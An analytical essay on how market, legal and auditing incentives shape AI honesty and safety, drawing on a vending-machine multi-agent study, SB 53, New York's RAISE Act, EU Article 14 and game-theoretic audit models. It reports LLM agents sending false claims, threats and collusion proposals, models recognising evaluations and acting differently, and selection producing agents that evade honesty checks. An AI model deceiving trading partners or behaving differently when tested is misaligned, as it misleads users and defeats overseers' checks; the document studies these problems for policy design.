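Trading partners have more reason to care about a lie if they will meet again. *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (Li, Acquisti and colleagues, 2026) analyses a simulation in which agents, typically four, run competing vending machines at the same location for a simulated year. Each agent starts with $500, pays a $2 daily fee and drops out after ten days of unpaid fees. The agents set prices, buy stock, and email one another to trade goods or propose deals. Their instructions are to run the business profitably, with no mention of honesty or deception.

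A language model classified 2,583 emails from 13 models, and a separate program checked factual claims against the simulation's records. The classifier labelled 12.6% of the emails misaligned, meaning they contained false claims, manipulation, threats or attempts at collusion. Two other models given the same task labelled 11.5% and 10.4% misaligned. About 65% of the misaligned emails contained false factual claims, such as a statement that the sender had made a payment when it hadn't.

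Li and colleagues also tested 12 of the models running their businesses alone. Average profit was $3,076 alone and $1,447 with competitors, and nine of the twelve earned less under competition. This comparison covers only profit and survival. An agent alone has no rivals to email, so the study cannot show whether competition made the agents less honest.

It therefore gives the other two experiments only partial support. Agents do make false statements to trading partners without encouragement, but the study does not establish that this raises their earnings. How often a model sent misaligned emails did not correlate with how much it earned when running alone, and the study does not compare those rates with earnings in the shared market, which is the comparison needed for an argument about selection. The odds of a misaligned email also fell by about 10% every 30 days, or roughly three-quarters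 over a year. This is the opposite of a drift towards deception, but Li and colleagues cannot say what caused it. The agents may have settled into routines or had less use for such tactics near the end. Bankruptcies may also have changed the mix of agents, but they can't be the whole explanation because the decline also appears within individual agents.

### Passing an honesty check by being wrong

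A check could back up an honesty instruction by comparing an agent's statements with what it internally represents as true, using tools that read a neural network's inner workings. Hendrycks argues that selection can get around this through self-deception. An agent that praises a product it knows is mediocre will fail the check, but one that has come to represent the product as excellent will pass and sell just as well. If operators keep the agents that pass and copy the ones that sell, they will end up with agents that sincerely make false claims.

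The difficulty is that an agent can be honest, in that its statements match its beliefs, without being truthful, because those beliefs may not match the facts. A check on honesty doesn't stop its beliefs from shifting towards whatever sells. Training can push them the same way. People who reward an AI system for telling the truth can only reward what they believe to be true, so where they are mistaken, they reward it for sharing the mistake.

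Ying and colleagues report something that resembles self-deception. They asked agents whether their own statements had been deceptive and compared the answers with the auditor's. After free or honesty-guided reflection, the agents recognised every deceptive statement. After deception-guided reflection, Gemini recognised 67% and Qwen 70%. But an agent that denies a lie may know that it lied, and self-reports can't show whether it believes its denial. These agents were also encouraged to deceive and had no honesty check to evade, so the result doesn't test the process Hendrycks describes.

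The vending emails are more useful for judging how much an honesty check would catch. Of the emails with false factual claims, 131 came with a summary of the sender's reasoning, and the main classifier found a confirmed intention to mislead in none of them. The two other models found it in 4 of 127 and 5 of 105. The summaries leave out part of the reasoning, so the classifiers will have missed some intentions, and many of the claims may have been ordinary mistakes. Either way, a check that looked for knowing lies in those summaries would have passed nearly all of these emails, and the recipients would still have been misled. Checking the claims against the facts avoids this problem, but it only works when somebody can look up the facts.

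### Making honesty pay

GPT-4o's performance in the bidding experiment depended heavily on whether it could see the private profiles. As auditor, it could see them, and it agreed closely with human experts about which turns were deceptive. When it acted as the client without them, it hired the bidders who made the false claims. Human experts chose the same winner 96% of the time in a sample of 50 sessions, so letting the client ask for proof would help more than making it cleverer.

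Proof helps honest sellers because liars can't supply it. A marketplace that holds the product description could check each pitch against it before showing the pitch to anyone. El and Zou used GPT-4o for a similar check, and its verdicts on sales pitches matched a human's in 18 of 20 cases. They suggest using such checks during training, but caution that no single check will catch every kind of harm. Vague claims would probably get past this one. In one of their examples, a trained model claimed that a watch case was made of silicone, which the product description didn't mention, while another claimed only "high-quality materials". Checking would stop the first claim and make the second more attractive to sellers, unless buyers learned to discount vague praise.

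Someone also has to check the claims. In the vending simulation, 755 emails contained a claim that the sender could have verified with its own tools, but the sender had checked any such claim immediately before sending in only about a fifth of them. Checking did not guarantee accuracy. All 137 false claims about payments concerned transactions that the sender could look up in its bank records, and in 73% of cases it had read those records within the past simulated day. Li and colleagues did not measure how often recipients checked what they were told, but a buyer's agent might be just as careless. The researchers think developers should consider requiring agents to check a fact before asserting it, and they want a controlled experiment to test whether this would reduce false claims.

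Refunds work after the sale. Suppose that a job sells for P and costs the seller c, that an honest bid wins with probability h and a deceptive one with probability w, and that a deceived buyer discovers the lie with probability d and gets the full price back. An honest bid earns h(P − c) on average and a deceptive one earns w(P − c − dP), so honesty pays better once

d > (1 − h/w) × (P − c)/P

If Qwen's success rates in the new scenarios, 67% and 100%, are taken at face value, buyers need to discover only about 10% of lies for refunds to deter lying on a job that sells for $5,000 and costs the seller $3,500. If the work costs the seller almost nothing, they need to discover 33%, because the seller loses little by giving the money back. Refunds may therefore deter human contractors better than AI agents, whose work is often cheap to produce. Refunds also give dishonest buyers a reason to complain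 about good work, so someone must be able to establish what was promised and what was delivered.

Reputation adds the loss of future business. If an honest seller earns π from each deal and the buyer returns each time with probability β, the future deals are worth βπ/(1 − β). A lie that earns an extra G is profitable only if G exceeds that amount multiplied by d, the probability of detection. With invented figures of 100 for π and 150 for G, lying to a buyer who returns 90% of the time becomes unprofitable once d passes about 17%. If the buyer returns only half the time, losing that buyer's business is not enough to deter the lie even when detection is certain, so other buyers would have to hear about it.

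This assumes that buyers respond to a lie by leaving. The vending agents often responded with deception of their own. Receiving a misaligned email from a trading partner raised the odds of sending one back by a factor of 1.65, or 1.42 when Li and colleagues compared each agent only with itself. Such retaliation punishes the deceiver but also spreads deception. Agents also broke many of their promises, carrying out 31.5% of the transfers they promised in neutral emails and 56.9% of those they promised in misaligned ones. A partner who judged agents by the honesty of their emails would therefore have learned little about which ones would deliver.

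Hendrycks's doubt about reciprocity, that people may have little to offer, also applies to reputation. But commercial agents still need customers, so for now the more practical problem is that an operator can shut down an agent with a bad record and launch an identical copy under a new name. A bad reputation then costs the operator no more than the new name does. Past lies would reduce future sales only if the record followed the operator.

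## Disclosure laws and independent audits of AI developers

A bad record hurts a seller only if buyers can find it, and until recently AI developers decided for themselves what to publish about their models' safety. California and New York now have laws that require the largest developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. Neither law sets a minimum level of safety for models, so any effect they have on competition depends largely on how others use the information.

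### From publication to profit

For disclosure to change payoffs, a careful developer first has to publish something that a careless rival couldn't. A customer, insurer, investor or regulator then has to read it, understand the difference and act on it, by switching supplier, lowering a premium, offering cheaper capital or inspecting the careless rival more often. Finally, the reward has to exceed the cost of the extra safety.

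The shares of customers who pass each step multiply, so one weak step can cancel the effect of the others. If nobody acts on the disclosures, they add paperwork for everyone without rewarding safety. In an invented example, extra safety costs a developer $50 million a year, and the customers it competes for are worth $2 billion a year in profit. If half of that business belongs to customers who see the disclosures, a fifth of those can interpret them, and 30% of those are free to switch, then 3% of the business moves. That is worth $60 million, which is more than the extra safety costs. If only a tenth of the customers who see the disclosures can interpret them, the gain falls to $30 million, and a careless competitor keeps its advantage.

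### What California and New York require

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, which the governor signed on 29 September 2025, covers "frontier models", defined as general-purpose models whose training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, including any later fine-tuning. Anyone who trains one must publish a short report when releasing it, with basics such as its intended uses. Developers whose revenue, together with their affiliates', exceeded $500 million in the previous year must also publish and follow a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. With each new model, they must summarise their risk assessments and state how far outside evaluators took part. About every three months, they must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from models they use internally.

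SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime by an unsupervised model, or a model's escape from control. Developers must also report "critical safety incidents", which include a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. The other kinds of critical safety incident require actual harm, which leaves many near misses unreported.

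New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act originally differed from California's SB 53, but an amendment brought it close to that law. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the original act in December 2025 and the negotiated amendment on 27 March 2026 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*). The amended act covers the same models as SB 53 (MultiState, *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*) and has the same revenue threshold (National Law Review, *New York's RAISE Act*, 2026). It also creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services that can make further rules (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026).

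| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Full duties for | Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million | The same |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours |
| Compulsory independent audit | No | No |
| Whistleblower protections in the act | Yes | No |
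| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million per violation |
| Enforcement | Attorney General | New office and Attorney General |

Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* is the source for the New York fine, and Davis Polk's *New York joins California regulating development frontier AI models* is the source for the division of enforcement. Mondaq's comparison, *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*, gives a maximum fine of $3 million for repeat violations, but it predates the final amendment.

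California and New York both considered compulsory audits and dropped them. A committee analysis for the California Assembly describes a draft of SB 53 that required annual third-party audits from 2030, a date chosen to give the young auditing industry time to grow. A later Assembly analysis records that amendments also cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million. MultiState reports that New York removed the audit requirement from the final version of its bill. Illinois's SB 315 goes further than either state by providing for annual independent audits, from 2028, of developers with more than $500 million in revenue.

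### Where the information stops

Much of what a buyer would most like to know never reaches the buyer. SB 53 exempts incident reports, and the summaries of risks from internal use, from California's public records law. From 2027 the Office of Emergency Services will publish an annual report on incidents, but in anonymised and aggregated form. Such a report may help legislators decide whether the industry needs more regulation. It can't move a customer from one developer to another, because it doesn't show which developer had the incidents. (There are reasons for secrecy, among them trade secrets and the risk of helping attackers.)

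The fines are also small, since $1 million is less than 0.2% of annual revenue for any developer large enough to face one. If skipping a safety measure saves $5 million and counts as one violation, the fine doesn't deter a developer from skipping it, even when detection is certain.

Requiring developers to follow their own frameworks also gives them a reason to keep those frameworks vague. It is easier to prove that a developer skipped a specific test it promised to run before every release than that it failed to do "appropriate testing". SB 53 limits this problem by listing ten topics that every framework must address, but it lets developers decide how demanding their commitments are. A careful developer that makes detailed commitments therefore takes on more legal risk than a vaguer rival, and needs customers or investors who value the detail enough to offset that risk.

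SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, which makes it harder for a careless developer to appear careful in its disclosures. It also protects employees who work on critical safety risks if they report serious dangers or violations. These employees are the best placed to notice a false statement.

The act requires smaller frontier developers, like large ones, to report incidents and avoid misleading statements. But its civil penalties apply only to large developers, so a smaller competitor can neglect these duties without risking a fine under the act. The California Legislature acknowledged that smaller companies' models may pose catastrophic risks in the future and might need further legislation.

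### Giving regulators a reason to enforce

Disclosure can also work through regulators, but they too respond to incentives. *Trust AI Regulation?* (Alalawi, Bova and colleagues, 2024) models these incentives as a game in which one user, one developer and one regulator meet in each round. The user either trusts and adopts the product or doesn't. The developer either pays c_P to make the product safe or saves the money. The regulator either pays c_R to enforce the rules or doesn't, and an enforcing regulator spends a further v to impose a penalty u on an unsafe developer. Users get a benefit b_U from a safe product and ε times as much from an unsafe one, so a negative ε means the unsafe product leaves them worse off. Users, developers and regulators each imitate members of their own group who are doing better.

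Let x be the share of users who trust, y the share of developers who build safely, and z the share of regulators who enforce. The advantage of each choice over its alternative is then

Trusting: b_U [y + ε(1 − y)]

Building safely: uxz − c_P

Enforcing: −c_R − x(1 − y)v

In the model, developers do better by building safely when the penalty for unsafe development, multiplied by the share of users who trust and the share of regulators who enforce, exceeds the cost of safety. The main examples set the penalty at 1.5 and the cost of safety at 0.5, so the product of the two shares must exceed one third. If 80% of users trust and 40% of regulators enforce, the product is 0.32, and developers still gain by being unsafe.

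However, regulators always do worse by enforcing the rules, because neglecting their work saves them money and loses them nothing. Enforcement therefore dies out, and then safe development does too, no matter how severe the official penalty is. People keep using AI if even unsafe products benefit them; otherwise, everyone stops.

One remedy is for the government to pay regulators a reward R for catching an unsafe developer. The advantage of enforcing becomes −c_R + x(1 − y)(R − v), which is positive only while there are enough unsafe developers to catch. With c_R = 0.5 and R − v = 1.5, as in one set of simulations, and all users trusting (x = 1), regulators gain from enforcing if more than a third of developers are unsafe (1 − y > 1/3). Once enough developers become safe, regulators stop enforcing, unsafe developers return, and the cycle repeats.

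In the model, an average of one third of developers are unsafe over a full cycle. Doubling the penalty doesn't change that share. It halves the average share of regulators who enforce, because fewer inspections are then enough to make safe and unsafe development equally profitable. Doubling regulators' net reward or halving the cost of enforcement cuts the average share of unsafe developers to one sixth. The penalty must still exceed the cost of safety, or developers would ignore even certain punishment. Once it does, improving regulators' incentives works better in this model than raising the penalty further.

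Alalawi and colleagues also consider users who refuse to adopt AI when the regulator has a bad reputation. Regulators in the model receive funding b_R only when people use AI, so neglect now costs them that money. *Do LLMs trust AI regulation?* (2025), which replays the game with language models as players, suggests that the funding could come from taxes on AI sales. When everyone trusts and every developer is safe, enforcing earns a regulator b_R − c_R more than neglect. Safe development therefore sustains itself if two conditions hold:

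u > c_P and b_R > c_R

When the benefit to regulators (b_R) was 4 and their cost of enforcement (c_R) was 0.5, simulated populations of 100 users, 100 developers and 100 regulators settled on trust, enforcement and safety. They did not when c_R was 5, and discerning users could then even do harm by rejecting products that were useful despite their flaws. The cost of evaluating a frontier model therefore matters, and Alalawi and colleagues note that evaluators compete with developers for computing power and skilled staff.

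New York partly meets these conditions, since developers there will pay assessments to fund an oversight office. To meet the rest, the office would have to lose funding when it does its job badly, and users would have to know when it has done so.

### When buyers choose between products

In Alalawi and colleagues' game, a safe developer gains no more from a trusting user than an unsafe one does, so its only advantage is avoiding the penalty. The results support publishing information about regulators' performance, but the model doesn't test whether buyers would reward a safer developer. Alalawi and colleagues leave choice between AI systems and the relocation of companies to avoid strict rules to future research. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (Han, Leibo and colleagues, 2026) still lists the joint evolution of firms, users and regulators as an open problem in the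 field.

*The Two Genie Game* (Lewis-Sandy, 2026), another mathematical model, does let buyers choose between products. One AI agent does whatever makes the user feel satisfied. The other checks each request for harm to the user and the community, and may refuse it or propose a change. The second agent is less pleasant to deal with, so it can win only if users learn from experience. The model assumes that users can tell afterwards when the first agent let them down, that they tell one another, and that the community's memory of harm never fades.

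Even then, the audited agent has to pass a critical level of adoption, after which it almost certainly takes over. If it falls short, the community drifts back to the flattering agent. The community must also reach that level before it runs out of a limited resource such as patience or money, which is possible only if the community's effective size is small enough. Disclosures would help if they showed which product caused which harm, rather than just an anonymised total.

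However, an audited agent that outcompetes others can lock in harms if its audit weighs them differently from the community the agent serves, or ignores those that take a long time to appear. A law that requires every developer to publish scores on one official test carries a similar risk, because buyers will reward whatever the test measures.

Customers can also check products themselves. *Trust or Check?* (2026) defines trust as checking a partner's conduct less often, and models repeated dealings between users and developers. In the model, easy checking encourages trustworthy development, but when checking is hard, competition lets companies shift growing risks onto their users. A disclosure law could make checking easier by requiring results in a common format, but SB 53 lets each developer choose its own thresholds and methods, which makes comparison harder.

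### How to pay an auditor

Auditors can check AI developers for people who lack the time or expertise, but someone then has to know whether the auditors are good. *Both eyes open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) compares two ways for a government to pay private auditors when it can't observe their quality directly. Under a bounty, an auditor earns a payment g for catching an unsafe company. Under a "vigilant incentive", every auditor receives g but has to return it if the government finds that the auditor missed unsafe conduct.

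In the main example, a diligent auditor catches an unsafe company 60% of the time and spends 1 unit more than a lazy auditor, who catches none. The payment is 1.2. Companies see how diligent their auditor is before deciding how to behave, and some are safe only when the auditor is diligent. The table shows what auditors earn.

| Companies' behaviour | Bounty: diligent | Bounty: lazy | Vigilant: diligent | Vigilant: lazy |
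|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always safe | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Always unsafe | −0.28 | 0 | −0.57 | 0 |
| Safe only under a diligent auditor | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |

Diligence is profitable for auditors only when companies adapt to the auditor and the government uses the vigilant incentive. A larger bounty would make diligence profitable while every company was unsafe. But once companies adapt, a diligent auditor finds no unsafe companies, so it earns nothing from even a large bounty. It then stops investing in diligence, and the companies become unsafe again. Bova and colleagues compare this result to the credit rating agencies that overlooked new risks before the financial crisis of 2007–8.

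Companies in the model race for a prize. Those that skip safety move 1.5 times as fast as those that don't, but run a 60% risk of disaster. If an auditor catches a company skipping safety, its speed falls to half the safe speed. The next table gives a company's average earnings under these assumptions. It restores a speed factor that is missing from one cell of the published payoff table, although the paper's thresholds depend on that factor.

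| | Against a safe rival | Against an unsafe rival |
|---|---|---|
| Lazy auditor: safe company | 49 | −1 |
| Lazy auditor: unsafe company | 60 | 30 |
| Diligent auditor: safe company | 49 | 39 |
| Diligent auditor: unsafe company | 44 | 25 |

When auditors are lazy, a company earns more by being unsafe, whatever its rival does. Once auditors catch about 43% of unsafe companies, a company earns more by being safe, again regardless of its rival. This change depends on a sanction much harsher than a $1 million fine, in which a company that is caught loses most of its chance of winning the race.

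Auditors profit from diligence only if the vigilant payment, g, exceeds the extra cost of a thorough audit divided by 1 − p², where p is the chance that a lazy auditor catches an unsafe company. In the example, this means g > 1. Much larger payments lead auditors to slow companies down even where the risks are small. The incentives also do less good in concentrated markets, as Bova et al. (2024) found in the journal version when they reduced the number of AI companies from 50 to 10. This matters because very few companies train frontier models.

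The government also has to discover what auditors miss. If it discovers only a fraction q of the lazy auditors' failures, those auditors keep an average payment of g(1 − q), and diligence is more profitable only when g exceeds 1/q. The payment must be above 2 if the government discovers 50% of failures, and above 10 if it discovers 10%. Confidential incident reports do little for buyers, but they could help the government discover these failures.

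The model matches companies with auditors, but a developer free to choose could look for a lenient one. AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* raises this objection to several proposals for licensed private verifiers, including the federal FRONTIER Act, introduced in the House in July 2026. Under most such schemes, developers would select and pay the organisations that certify them. If leniency brings an auditor extra fees worth 2 units, the payment in Bova and colleagues' example has to exceed 3 units to keep diligence profitable. Assigning auditors at random, or having a public body choose them, would remove those extra fees.

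A register of AI auditors, the subject of California's AB 1405, could help customers and regulators tell careful auditors from lazy ones. A list of names alone would not help much, since lazy auditors can register too. If each entry also recorded which developers the auditor had passed and what went wrong afterwards, auditors would have the kind of public reputation that, in Alalawi and colleagues' model, makes regulators enforce the rules.

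### Passing the test

Even a diligent auditor can measure the wrong thing. Hendrycks gives the analogy of Volkswagen's emissions software, which detected tests from clues such as steering wheel position, speed and how long the engine had been running. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides, and Volkswagen avoided costs that a manufacturer had to pay if it really cleaned up its engines.

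An AI model can also recognise signs that it is being tested without being programmed to. In September 2025 Apollo Research, which evaluates AI models for deceptive behaviour, and OpenAI reported that this recognition, called evaluation awareness, rose from 2% to 20.6% during an experimental training run. Their study also found evidence that awareness of a test made models less likely to take covert actions, so a good score may partly reflect the model's recognition of the test. An honest developer could unknowingly publish a misleading score, and a rule against false statements wouldn't prevent that. Apollo Research's *Theories of Change for AI Auditing* lists overfitting to audits and false confidence among the limitations of auditing, and says that auditors' recommendations need regulatory authority behind them.

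The usual reply is that regulators can make merely looking safe less profitable. In an invented example, real safety costs a developer $50 million, passing the official test without it costs $10 million, and exposure would lose the developer $100 million in contracts. Real safety is then cheaper if the chance of exposure is above 40%. A test that the developer knows about in advance might expose a fake 5% of the time. If monitoring of the product in ordinary use independently exposes 40% of fakes, the combined chance is 43%, and faking costs more than real safety. Volkswagen's deception came to light in a similar way, after researchers at West Virginia University put portable measuring equipment in cars and drove them on ordinary roads.

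Unannounced checks work on the same principle, provided that the model can't distinguish them from real use. A surprise visit to a developer's office achieves little if inspectors give the model an artificial problem that it can easily identify as a test. Checks built from records of real tasks would be harder to identify, but they raise customer privacy concerns. Evaluators based inside a company might get better access to such records. SB 53 requires none of this. It requires developers to describe their use of outside evaluators, and a developer could comply by reporting that it used none.

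Regulators and developers can also keep some measures out of training, so that models aren't rewarded for doing well on them. OpenAI says that it hides a model's chain of thought, its written reasoning, from the automated graders that score the model in training, so that the model isn't rewarded for making its reasoning look good. Hiding a test works less well the more often developers use its results. A developer that trains twenty versions of a model and releases the one with the best score on a hidden test has selected for that score, even though no version trained on the test. An auditor would therefore need to limit how often a developer sees its results, and replace the tests before developers have used them to choose many models.

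## Legal requirements for human oversight

A human oversight rule requires that somebody be able to follow what an AI system is doing and stop it while it is in use, whereas audits and published test results describe how a model behaved before anyone relied on it. The rule's effect on competition depends on how carefully that person checks the system, because careful checking takes time and money, while approving everything takes almost none of either.

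### What Article 14 requires

The best-known legal requirement for human oversight of AI is Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024. It covers systems that the act classes as high-risk. These include systems for uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring, credit scoring, policing and border control. They also include AI that serves as a safety component in products covered by the safety laws listed in Annex I, such as medical devices. Foreign companies that sell high-risk systems in the EU must also comply. Systems used only for military purposes are exempt.

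Most of the duties in Article 14 fall on the provider, the company that develops a system or sells it under its own name. The provider must make effective human oversight possible, either by building the means into the system or by specifying measures for the deployer, the organisation that uses it. The European Commission's *Article 14*, a text consolidated to July 2026, requires that the deployer's staff be able to understand the system's limits, notice malfunctions, interpret its output correctly and stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output without thinking. They must also be able to overrule the system or halt it with a stop button or similar means. Deployers must assign oversight to people with the competence, training and authority to do it, as compliance-kit-ejs.pages.dev's *Human Oversight (Article 14 EU AI Act)* explains.

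Article 14 does not generally require anyone to approve individual decisions. The exception is remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a database, where two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it. This requirement does not apply in policing, migration, border control or asylum if it is disproportionate under EU or national law.

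National authorities enforce the act and can order a company to withdraw a system from the market. According to the compliance site agentliability-eu.pages.dev, the maximum fine for breaching Article 14 is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, and the act sets no minimum level of oversight.

The threat of exclusion from the market changes providers' payoffs. Making a system cheaper by leaving out the means to interpret or stop it gains them nothing if they can't sell it. Inspectors can check for a stop button or a readable display by examining the product, although providers of most Annex III systems assess their own compliance before sale. Checking whether a deployer's staff pay attention is much harder. The 2025 paper *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* argues that traditional compliance testing cannot easily establish whether oversight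 under the act is effective, since that depends partly on whether people remain aware of their own tendency to over-rely on the system.

### The delay to 2027 and 2028

Companies do not have to comply with Article 14 yet. The act originally set the start for August 2026 for Annex III systems and August 2027 for Annex I systems. The Digital Omnibus on AI, a 2026 amending law, moved these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14*.

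Supporters of a delay argued that the rules would hurt European competitiveness. In July 2025 executives of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and the AI developer Mistral, asked for a two-year pause and complained of unclear and overlapping rules. That September Mario Draghi, a former Italian prime minister who had written a report for the EU on its competitiveness, called for a pause in the high-risk rules until their drawbacks were clearer. When the Commission proposed the Omnibus in November 2025, it gave the more practical reason that the technical standards for complying with the rules were late, and that complying without them would cost more.

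Foreign rivals face the same duties inside the EU, so the rules put European firms at a disadvantage mainly when they sell elsewhere or are too small to spread the fixed costs of compliance over many customers. The delay removes the head start of firms that prepared for August 2026, and until the new dates, the rules don't protect providers that have paid for good oversight tools from competitors that haven't.

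### Who pays for a careful reviewer

Suppose that a bank uses AI to decide loan applications and considers having an employee check each decision. The numbers in this example are invented. The AI makes a mistake in 2% of cases, the employee catches half of those, and each mistake costs the bank €200. A check therefore saves the bank 0.02 × 0.5 × €200 = €2 on average. If a check costs €3, the bank loses an average of €1 on every application it checks, and a rival that checks nothing can offer slightly cheaper loans.

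Now suppose that each mistake also costs the applicant €400, for example by wrongly denying a small business the money it needs. Counting both losses, a check that costs €3 is worth €6. The bank still won't pay for it, because most of the benefit goes to the applicant. A rule that makes both banks check removes the rival's advantage. Making the bank pay for the applicant's loss would also remove it, because the check would then be worth €6 to the bank.

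The calculation depends heavily on how many mistakes the employee catches. If the employee catches only a fifth of them, the check is worth €2.40 even with the applicant's losses included, and a law requiring the check would waste money.

A bank can also comply in appearance only. An employee who clicks "approve" on everything might cost €0.20 per application and catch nothing. Careful checking costs a net €1 per application after subtracting the savings from avoided mistakes, so the bank saves €0.80 per application by not checking, or €800,000 a year on a million applications. A €15 million fine would deter this if the chance of incurring it were above about 5% a year. Even that chance may be hard to reach, because an authority would have to prove that a person who was present, trained and equipped with a stop button was not really overseeing anything.

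### What happened to review when output doubled

Software companies offer some evidence on what happens to human review under pressure. Developers usually propose a change to a program by submitting a pull request, which a colleague reads before the change is merged into the code. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at one company. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year.

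By April 2026 the company had roughly reached the target, and about 90% of pull requests were labeled as AI-authored. The total number of pull requests had grown 3.1 times since early 2025, but the number of human reviewers had grown only 1.5 times.

| | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer, per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Share with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Share with a written comment from a human reviewer | about 39% | about 21% |
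| Share that a human approved without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| Share with an automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

On these figures, reviewers commented on about two-thirds more changes than before, so they had not stopped working. But the number of changes that no human reviewed rose roughly ninefold. The median reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, but approved about twice as many without comment as before. Approving a change without comment is not necessarily careless, since some changes need none, but someone who reviewed in name only would do the same.

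The company saw little sign of harm. Reverts, which undo an earlier change, did not become a larger share of pull requests, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-authored change with a bug fix than with a new feature. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but caution that neither measure captures outages or code that is hard to maintain. The result challenges the view that every change needs a human reader. It also fits Hendrycks's prediction that firms will drop checks after months without a correction, because a company that sees no harm has no commercial reason to hire more reviewers.

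The company paid for unlimited use of AI tools and had a target that counted merged changes, so review may decline less at other firms. Evidence from public code is mixed. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) finds that human review of ordinary pull requests stayed near 80% across 224 organisations that work on AI, while the rate for AI-written ones was typically lower, by a median of 8.1 percentage points. But the gap disappears when the analysis weights the figures by contributor, so a few prolific contributors may explain it. In open-source projects, *On Autopilot?* (2026) finds that most pull requests written jointly by a person and an AI closed without explicit review, and that those from people with little stake in the code got less scrutiny than those from core members. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) partly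 conflicts with this, finding that pull requests from four of the five agents it studied drew more comments than human ones, though those from all five merged faster.

### Telling a reviewer from a rubber stamp

Even attentive experts miss errors when a machine has already given them an answer. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to classify breast scans and showed them a category supposedly suggested by an AI system. The most experienced group chose the right category 82% of the time when the suggestion was right and 46% of the time when it was wrong. For the least experienced group, the figures were 80% and 20%. The suggestions were wrong far more often than a hospital would accept from a real product, which should have made the radiologists more cautious.

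These results suggest that a trained person with every power in Article 14 may still correct few mistakes. They also make nominal oversight hard to identify. The employee in the earlier example, who catches half of the errors of a system that is wrong 2% of the time, will approve 99% of its decisions if they never reject a correct one. Someone who never looks at the applications will approve 100%, but can match the careful employee's rate by rejecting one in a hundred at random.

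An inspector could do better by planting known errors among the real cases. A reviewer who catches half of all errors would miss ten planted ones in a row about once in a thousand attempts, while one who never looks would miss all ten every time. Airports test baggage screeners similarly, by projecting images of weapons onto X-rays of ordinary bags. The planted errors would have to resemble real ones, or reviewers would learn to spot the test. Article 14 doesn't require such tests, but deployers could run them, and a buyer of AI services could ask to see the share of planted errors caught.

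Reviewers also need something to examine, which the terse agents in the arithmetic market would not have given them. Careful review takes less effort when a provider designs its system to be quick to check, and this may improve oversight more than a higher fine would.

### California's rule on firing

California has adopted a narrower rule that requires more in each case it covers. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 947, the No Robo Bosses Act, on 30 September 2026, and it applies from 1 July 2027. The Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney's *Legislature Approves No Robo Bosses Act of 2026* (2026) called it the first such law in the United States.

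Under the final text in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026), an employer may not rely solely on an automated system to discipline or fire an employee. An employer that relies on one "primarily" must have a human corroborate the decision, and may not use the system's output if the reviewer can't corroborate it or finds it inaccurate, incomplete or misleading. A much broader bill that Newsom vetoed in 2025 would have covered hiring, promotion and most other employment decisions, protected independent contractors as well as employees, and required employers to give notice before using a system, according to National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace*.

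The act leaves room for nominal review. The reviewer may corroborate a decision using the same data the system used, which makes it easy to repeat the system's mistake. National Law Review's *California's 'No Robo Bosses Act'* also notes that the act doesn't define "primarily relies", so an employer can claim that the software was one consideration among several.

The civil penalty is $500 per violation. If a careful review takes $150 of a manager's time and a nominal one takes $5, the penalty alone deters nominal review only when the chance of incurring it exceeds 29%. Public enforcers can also seek punitive damages in court, which would lower that threshold.

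The act improves on most oversight rules by informing the person with the best reason to complain. The employer must give a fired employee written notice that it relied primarily on an automated system and that a human corroborated the result. The employee can then ask for a description of the data. If the case reaches court and an enforcer shows that the employer used such a system, the employer must prove that it complied or that it did not rely primarily on the system. An employer with no record of a real review would find that difficult.

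The rule applies to private and public employers in California, so local competitors bear the same cost. It does not apply where a collective agreement explicitly waives it and meets certain conditions. It also exempts systems that employers need in order to comply with federal requirements for developing defence products.

### A commander's choice

Military competition differs because the rival that skips human review may be an enemy. In Hendrycks's example, wartime leaders can escape certain defeat by accepting a 10% risk of losing control of their weapons. Whether they should accept it depends on how much worse losing control would be than losing the war.

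Give victory a value of 1, defeat a value of 0 and loss of control a value of −k. Let p be the chance of losing control, w the chance of winning with autonomous weapons that stay under control, and h the chance of winning without them. Leaders do better by handing over control if

(1 − p)w − pk > h

In Hendrycks's case, p is 0.1 and h is 0. If autonomous weapons guarantee victory as long as they stay under control, w is 1 and the condition becomes k < 9, so the leaders should accept the risk unless going from defeat to loss of control is more than nine times as bad as going from victory to defeat. If they would have an even chance of winning without the weapons, the limit falls to 4. A leader who cares only whether the government survives may put k close to zero, since defeat would end it anyway, while a neutral country that the weapons might attack would put k much higher.

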